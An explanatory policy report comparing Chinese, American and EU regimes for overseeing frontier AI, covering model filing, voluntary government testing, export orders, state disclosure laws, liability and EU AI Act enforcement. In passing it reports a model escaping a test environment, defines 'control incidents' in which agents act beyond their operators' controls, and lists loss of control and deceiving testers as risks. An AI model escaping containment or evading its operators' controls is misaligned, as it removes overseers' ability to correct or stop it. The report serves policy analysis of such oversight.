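Some firms have become more cautious in practice. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August.

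These changes are more impressive than the written commitments because the companies gave something up to make them. They followed a draft export ban and other signals from the government, which supports the view that Beijing can change companies' behaviour without passing a law. The timing is not proof, because the companies also had their own reasons to avoid being linked to attacks. The security company CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The companies have not published thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous a model would have to be before a company cancelled its release.

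### Early control and late testing

Filing lets Chinese officials decide whether to allow a chatbot before the public can use it, a power that most American law does not give officials. The developer has to satisfy a reviewer, as drug companies in the United States have had to since before thalidomide. The Chinese state also writes rules quickly. TC260 began work on a formal standard for grading AI risks ten days after it published version 2.0 of the Framework. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn general guidance into binding technical standards much faster than the United States would.

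Speed is less useful when the tests are weak, and Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. They also judged that controlling political content would remain the main purpose of China's binding rules. Chinese laboratories have since published serious research on dangerous capabilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners built PACEbench, which tests whether models can carry out realistic cyberattacks. None of the seven models they tested could get past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that the threat was not yet significant. The attacks of 2026 have made that conclusion out of date. A British government institute, rather than a Chinese one, reported Kimi K3's escape from a test environment.

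Tse argued that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. If he is right, China's weakness on catastrophic risk comes more from official priorities, which leaders can change quickly, than from ignorance. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control.

Changing priorities would do less to address the risks of open weights. TC260 recognised in version 3.0 that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also fairly criticised closed models because outsiders find their safeguards difficult to inspect. Openness helps defenders too. Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models, used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in in July 2026 after more restricted American models had proved less useful. This supports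 publishing models that are good at defence and not especially dangerous, but the argument is much weaker once a model can help a novice make a pathogen, because a software update cannot protect people from disease.

The government has its own reasons to keep models open and widely used. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones, according to research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face cited in the Chinese commentary. Wang said that China would keep encouraging open development through 2030. The planning commission and the industry ministry are therefore both preparing safety rules for an industry that they also want to expand. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear regulator was likewise part of a ministry that promoted the industry it regulated. The CAC is less exposed to this conflict because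 its main task is control, although it answers to the same leaders.

Chinese analysts reply that development and safety support each other. Wen argued that innovation without safety could become destructive, and that safeguards should be stricter where the risk is higher. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, gave growth more weight. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. At the same forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

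Gao's approach would spare harmless models and concentrate on dangerous ones, but it requires someone to recognise a dangerous system in advance. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know beforehand when one will exceed the limits they have set for it. China relies on those companies for the first assessment, and its filing process does not require a second assessment for models they never offer to the public.

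## How does the United States leave AI safety to firms, courts and states?

American developers also test their own models before release, but they do not need government permission to release them. The federal government tests models only if the developers agree. A few states require large developers to publish safety policies but let them decide most of the contents. Courts can order a company to pay damages after someone has been harmed.

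| Layer | Main instruments in late 2026 | What it can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Voluntary testing, a voluntary accord, export controls, consumer-protection law | Test it if the developer agrees, or restrict foreigners' access |
| States | Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 | Demand information and fine a developer that breaks its own policy |
| Developers | Safety frameworks and internal tests | Delay, restrict or cancel it |
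| Courts | Negligence and product-liability suits | Award damages, or in rare cases order a change |

### Federal testing by invitation

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the federal government's main attempt at compulsory oversight of frontier models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers above the compute threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of their red-team tests. Officials could read the reports but could not use the order to block a release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

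The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department to test models, survived the revocation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It has never had the power to demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release.

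CAISSI is also small and unstable. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

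Some observers think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. But the White House wants American developers to stay ahead, so it has a reason to soften a finding that would delay one of them. Outsiders would be more likely to notice any softening if CAISI still published its results.

CAISSI still helps to produce useful tests. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, worked with it on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have harmless or dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best models answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models to pass. But Meta,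 which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a tested company has a stake in the company that made the test.

The security agencies run a second federal testing scheme, set up by an executive order of 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave them 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

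The benchmark covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control, except where these involve hacking. The 30-day period comes before release to outside partners, so a developer may already have been using the model internally for months.

Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. She proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards first. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on developers' money. The extra step would take time, but Liu thought the delay manageable.

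The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials had disclosed neither the document nor a starting date, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the document was still unpublished in September. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since a published test is easy to train for, but that reason does not apply to the procedure, such as who sees the results and what happens after a bad result.

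### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order disclaiming any approval requirement, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but complied. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported the next day that the company had disabled both models for every customer.

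American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so an order about exports could cover foreign staff in California. Anthropic probably switched the models off for Americans too because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

This order is the best evidence that Washington can halt a model, and it meets the speed criterion better than any licensing procedure would. But it is a poor substitute for a power designed for safety. It restricted who could use the models, so a company able to verify citizenship could have kept serving Americans. It would not stop a training run staffed by US citizens, and no published safety standard specifies what would trigger such an order or end it. The government could also use the same kind of order against a company that has annoyed the president.

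Later in June, Hale (2026) reported in *'Way out of line'* that the government faced a lawsuit over the restriction on foreign access. Challengers of export controls start at a disadvantage because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual court review of agency action. If the directive rested on that act, opponents would need narrower grounds, such as a constitutional claim.

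### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
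- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight. The accord's text says that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign (*Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Hindustan Times).

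External audit is the accord's most valuable promise, but it is left largely undefined. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement names no common auditor and no single testing method, so a developer can choose both the auditor and the questions. Even under much tighter arrangements, the independent adviser for the Nimrod aircraft accepted a bad safety case. The developers can also limit evaluators' access and end the evaluations altogether, according to the full Associated Press report in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

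The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, may give the accord some indirect force. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promises an audit and never holds one could be accused of deception. The FTC can demand documents and seek court orders, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of the whole industry. Axios reported that the investigation had begun weeks earlier.

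The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has another role that may conflict with his work there. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that includes Ferguson and whose stated task is to keep America ahead in the technology. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead it. The group has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and the government's role. It will also review how the government could respond better to AI incidents under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes the group's job as coordination rather than conventional regulation.

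Clayton can bring secret intelligence and technical staff to the problem, which a consumer agency could not. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the two appointments showed the administration was pushing to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. In his view, this overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

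On 16 October three federal agencies published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's controls. The definition excludes attacks in which a criminal tricks the agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) lists the precautions, such as giving agents as little access as possible and resuming a training run only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the controls. The practices are voluntary, but a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful developer does, and a future statute could adopt the definition of a control incident.

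### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model above its compute threshold, with most duties falling on those with annual revenue over $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and they may not punish those who warn officials about catastrophic danger.

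The duty most relevant to prevention requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using models internally. China's filing procedure has no equivalent. But California's officials see only the company's own conclusions, and their agency specialises in earthquakes and wildfires.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine alone will not change a decision about a major release. A published framework may matter more in court, where an injured person can argue that the company fell short of its own standard.

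New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of similar size. It too requires a published framework and incident reports, and developers must register with a new office in the state's financial regulator. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Both states thus considered something close to a power to halt models but enacted disclosure requirements instead.

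State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered developers an incentive instead. Under its 2025 version, California would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and developers could have used a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Private certifiers might hire experts faster than a state can, but they would compete for developers' fees, and a lenient certifier could attract the most customers. The defence would also weaken lawsuits, one of the few penalties American developers face, so the bill would be worthwhile only if certificates were hard to get.

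Utah's HB 286 would have applied duties like SB 53's in a Republican state, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It would also have required a child-protection plan and given whistleblowers a right to sue. A House committee approved it without opposition. On 12 February 2026, the White House told a leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and the senate did not pass it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

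### The fight over preemption

The White House could oppose Utah's bill, but it had no power to repeal California's law. Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the US Constitution, but this normally requires a statute from Congress or a regulation authorised by one. An executive order alone is not enough. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, has made this argument at every stage of the dispute.

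On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money in a federal broadband programme.

In July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department had already sued over Colorado's act. Colorado replaced it in May with a weaker law before any court had ruled. The administration can therefore get state laws weakened without winning a case, because lawsuits cost money and legislatures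 can back down.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. One clause would stop states from imposing new obligations on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, areas where California and New York have legislated.

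On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this clause to set a federal minimum, so that any more protective state law would stay in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not yet released the full text.

The industry argues that AI rules should be consistent across states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued in a debate on 1 December that conflicting rules cost smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of laws on age checks or deepfakes, but it is a weak argument against frontier laws, which are written in similar terms and whose main duties begin at $500 million of revenue. CCIA also estimates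 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this rests mostly on its own assumption that companies would adopt AI faster.

Fiefia, who took part in the same debate, wants states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He is probably right, since a pathogen released in Nevada could spread to other states and only the federal government has the relevant intelligence. But if Congress overrode SB 53 before an equally strong federal law took effect, developers would have fewer duties than they do now. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid that risk and let a state tighten its rules after a near miss.

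### What safety frameworks bind developers to

Most of the frameworks that SB 53 requires commit the developer to certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. OpenAI's, for instance, has a "High" level that requires safeguards before release and a "Critical" level that requires them during development too. The company chooses the levels, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

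Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, pledged to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development.

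The argument is reasonable for one company, but every leading developer can make it. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved a similar right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Promises of this kind are weakest during a close race, when developers are most tempted to neglect safety. Some developers still paused training voluntarily in 2026, but the change removed a commitment that outsiders could have held Anthropic to.

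SB 53 did not prevent the change. A large developer must follow its current framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore penalizes a company for secretly breaking its promise but lets it weaken that promise openly. The main remaining deterrent is public criticism, along with the possibility that a lawyer will later show the old version to a jury.

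### How a lawsuit works

A person harmed by an AI model can sue in two main ways. In a negligence claim, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. In a product-liability claim, they argue that the product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning. Many states let people win such a claim without proving that the company was careless, but American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product.

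In the leading test case, Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with a chatbot. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed, including product liability. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

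The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages, but no one had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility in November and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Other families have since filed similar suits.

Lawsuits can also uncover information. Before a trial, a procedure called discovery lets each side obtain the other's documents and question its staff under oath. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI over the company's structure, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo to board members criticising Sam Altman's honesty. No disclosure law would have revealed that memo. But companies often ask judges to keep evidence secret, and a settlement can end a case before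 much of that evidence becomes public.

Lawsuits over chatbot-related deaths are an imperfect guide to how courts would handle a catastrophe, because they involve one victim and a complete record of the conversation. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, the developer would blame the terrorist, and lawyers might struggle to prove that the attack could not have happened without the model's help. A judge can order a company to stop before any harm occurs, but someone has to bring a case with convincing evidence of imminent danger, and the people most likely to have that evidence are the developer's employees.

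### The limits of damages

The judgment-proof problem is hardest to solve for the largest risks. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a developer worth $500 billion would expect to lose only $50 million, because it cannot pay more than it is worth.

Managers consider their reputations and families as well as money, and many say they worry about catastrophic risk. But the calculation shows that the law gives a cautious manager little help in persuading the rest of the company.

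Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages (payments above the victim's loss) after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it still had the money.

Suppose the same release also has a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that causes $100 million of harm and reveals the danger.

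| Damages the developer must pay | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|
| For the catastrophe only, up to everything it owns | $50 million |
| Also for the smaller accident | $51 million |
| Also punitive damages of nine times the smaller loss | $60 million |
| Punitive damages of $94.9 billion instead | $1 billion |

The third row is roughly what American law allows now. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional. The award in the last row is 949 times the loss. Weil's supporters can answer that the Court has sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm that could have happened, which here is enormous. Even so, Weil's idea fails for dangers that give no warning, and no one can claim damages for a near miss that injures nobody. The idea also gives companies a powerful reason to hide smaller accidents, so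 it would need strong reporting duties and whistleblower protection.

Compulsory insurance works better for small developers than for large ones. A start-up worth $1 billion faces an expected loss of only $100,000 from the same risk. If the law made it buy $50 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $5 million. An insurer might also refuse to cover a careless company at any price. The same policy would not increase the most a developer worth $500 billion could lose, and no insurer could pay $10 trillion. Insurers also set premiums from records of past losses, which do not exist for AI catastrophes. In 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

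Both fixes depend on a jury estimating the chance of a catastrophe after an accident or an insurer estimating it before one. Those estimates take the same testing skill that a regulator would need, and the federal centre responsible for developing that skill has a budget of $10 million a year.

### Who could stop a dangerous model?

The American system spreads warnings about AI dangers better than it acts on them. An engineer who finds a danger can go to a state official, a reporter, a member of Congress or a lawyer, and no single person can silence all of them. Dividing power between the federal government and the states also protects the rules. Trump could revoke Biden's reporting requirement on his own, but California's SB 53 is still in force after a year of federal opposition to state AI laws.

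The same division means that officials who learn of a danger may lack the power to act on it. The NSA may learn from a classified test that a model can disable power grids, while California's attorney general, who can sue a developer for breaking its framework, may never see the result. Even if both knew, neither would have clear authority to stop the model because it is dangerous. The federal government could use export controls again if a president were willing to act against an American company and the courts let the order stand.

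Congress could settle the matter by statute. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and a federal power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes that Trahan is considering for the FRONTIER Act. They include wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, but not a federal power to halt deployment.

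Any such law would also need Republican votes. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. Democrats have won at least 259 House seats.

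## What does the European Union's rule-first approach require and enforce?

The European Union's AI Act, the kind of statute that the US Congress is still debating, puts binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. But developers don't need permission to release a model. They test it themselves, decide whether the risk is acceptable and explain the decision to the Commission's AI Office.

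### What the Omnibus postponed

In 2026 the EU delayed a large part of the AI Act, but not its rules on catastrophic risk. The delayed rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act mostly defines by their use, such as sorting job applicants, deciding who gets credit or guiding a medical device. Companies were supposed to follow these rules from August 2026. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

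Late technical standards were a major reason. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reported that European standards bodies were unlikely to finish them before late 2026. Critics also thought the drafting process was opaque and open to capture by rich technology companies.

The duties on general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, a year before enforcement, and the Omnibus did not change their timing. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the EU market into compliance. But the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's supervision to include AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and AI inside very large online platforms. Christoph (2026) warned in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this would strain an already understaffed office.

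### How the Commission classifies a model

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations normally counts as a systemic-risk model, but the European Commission's text of *Article 52* lets its developer argue that the model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. A company might say that it used most of the training compute for video generation and that the model knows little biology or programming. The company bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the strictest class if the Commission finds the evidence too weak.

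The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on criteria that include its size, abilities and reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a model that a developer failed to report. A developer that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

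Designation applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines identify these by whether they were trained with more than 10^23 operations and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A specialised model trained on viral genomes would probably fall outside the definition.

### Four duties and a code

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion. The European Commission's *Recital 114* says the evaluations should take place especially before the model first goes on the market, and that the company's own staff may do the testing.

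The article calls for standardised evaluation methods but does not specify which tests to use or how much risk is acceptable. Hardly any standardised methods exist for behaviour such as deceiving a tester. Until European standards for these models are published, developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply.

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), with nearly 1,000 other people taking part in the process. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the chapter on safety and security. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. A developer that follows the chapter goes through these steps:

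1. It writes a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework should cover models in development as well as those on the market, as the law firm Kennedys noted.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of the model. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation.
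3. It runs quick tests during development, at points it has chosen in advance, and completes a full assessment before release.
4. It compares the results with its own risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. It brings in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions.
6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report containing the results, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.
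7. It monitors the model after release, gives some independent evaluators free access and updates the report when the risk changes.

Signing is voluntary, and Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". In September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories included no major Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

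Companies that do not sign the EU code of practice have the same legal duties as signatories but must show in some other way that they meet them. They can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

### Risk tiers that developers set themselves

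A risk tier is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer changes its safeguards or plans. The Code requires tiers to be measurable and at least one to be beyond what the model can do now, so the developer has to say in advance which abilities would worry it. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

Under the Code, each company sets its own risk thresholds. Suppose one developer sets its threshold at a model that lets 20% of novices complete a key step in making a pathogen, and another sets it at 60%. A model that lets 40% of novices complete the step would cross the first company's threshold but not the second's, and both companies could say they had followed the Code. The AI Office may object, because following the Code is not conclusive proof of obeying the law, but the Act sets no figure that the Office could hold the second company to.

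METR (2025) published a template framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, but said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. A developer could file a similar framework and look diligent without reducing risks enough.

The EU's requirement for outside evaluators is stricter than California's, which only makes developers disclose how much outsiders were involved. But the developer chooses the evaluators, and it may skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal because, according to Christoph, very few people can assess frontier models.

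The AI Office learns that a powerful model is coming well before release, which most governments do not. But the developer doesn't have to send the Model Report, which explains in full why the model is safe, until the day of release. In some cases it can send a shorter version then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The Code gives European officials no waiting period like the 60 days in which American drug reviewers could object to thalidomide.

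### The powers in force since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, test a model, require changes, restrict sales and fine the developer. It sent information requests in August 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have compelled an evaluation, restricted a model or fined a developer under these rules.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
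|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and test results | Requests in August |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through independent experts | None |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| Interim measures (regulation of July 2026) | Keep a model off the market in an emergency | None |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

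According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model only to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientists. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Once an evaluation begins, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers ask for the source code, the model's weights and every level of access the company's employees have. The European Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers try. No American or British official has similar legal powers. The experts must declare their interests, and the Commission looks at their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

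Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request risks a fine. *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for refusing access or giving misleading information. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for these offences, which does not match the Act. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, or 3% of turnover. That is far more than California's $1 million, though a developer in a close race might still accept the fine to release a model early.

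Ordinary fining proceedings are also slow, since a developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can then go to the Court of Justice. The closest thing in Europe to a power to halt a model is in the July regulation, which lets the Commission order a developer to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

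The Commission's power to impose interim measures has two weaknesses. First, the Commission needs signs of an infringement, which may be hard to find if a developer did every test properly and a danger emerged anyway. Without them, it would have to run an evaluation before asking for safeguards. Second, the legal basis is open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under articles about the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provides for interim measures in the statute itself. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted.

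None of these provisions mentions stopping a training run. The Commission might require a pause in training by treating it as a safeguard, but its explicit powers concern the market.

### Thirty-eight people and a preference for talking

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI safety team had 38 of them and the regulation and compliance team 34. Some of the safety team may not test models, so 38 is probably an upper limit on the technical staff who do. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees across the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

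The office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began. The office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. This could help more than several extra testers would, because an engineer who has seen a bad result can tell officials which documents to ask for.

The office prefers dialogue with developers to using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice and says this would not change in August 2026. So far, enforcement of the AI Act resembles the private talks between Britain's Alkali Inspectorate and factory engineers, with fines in reserve, although the Act as written looks like Kagan's bureaucratic legalism.

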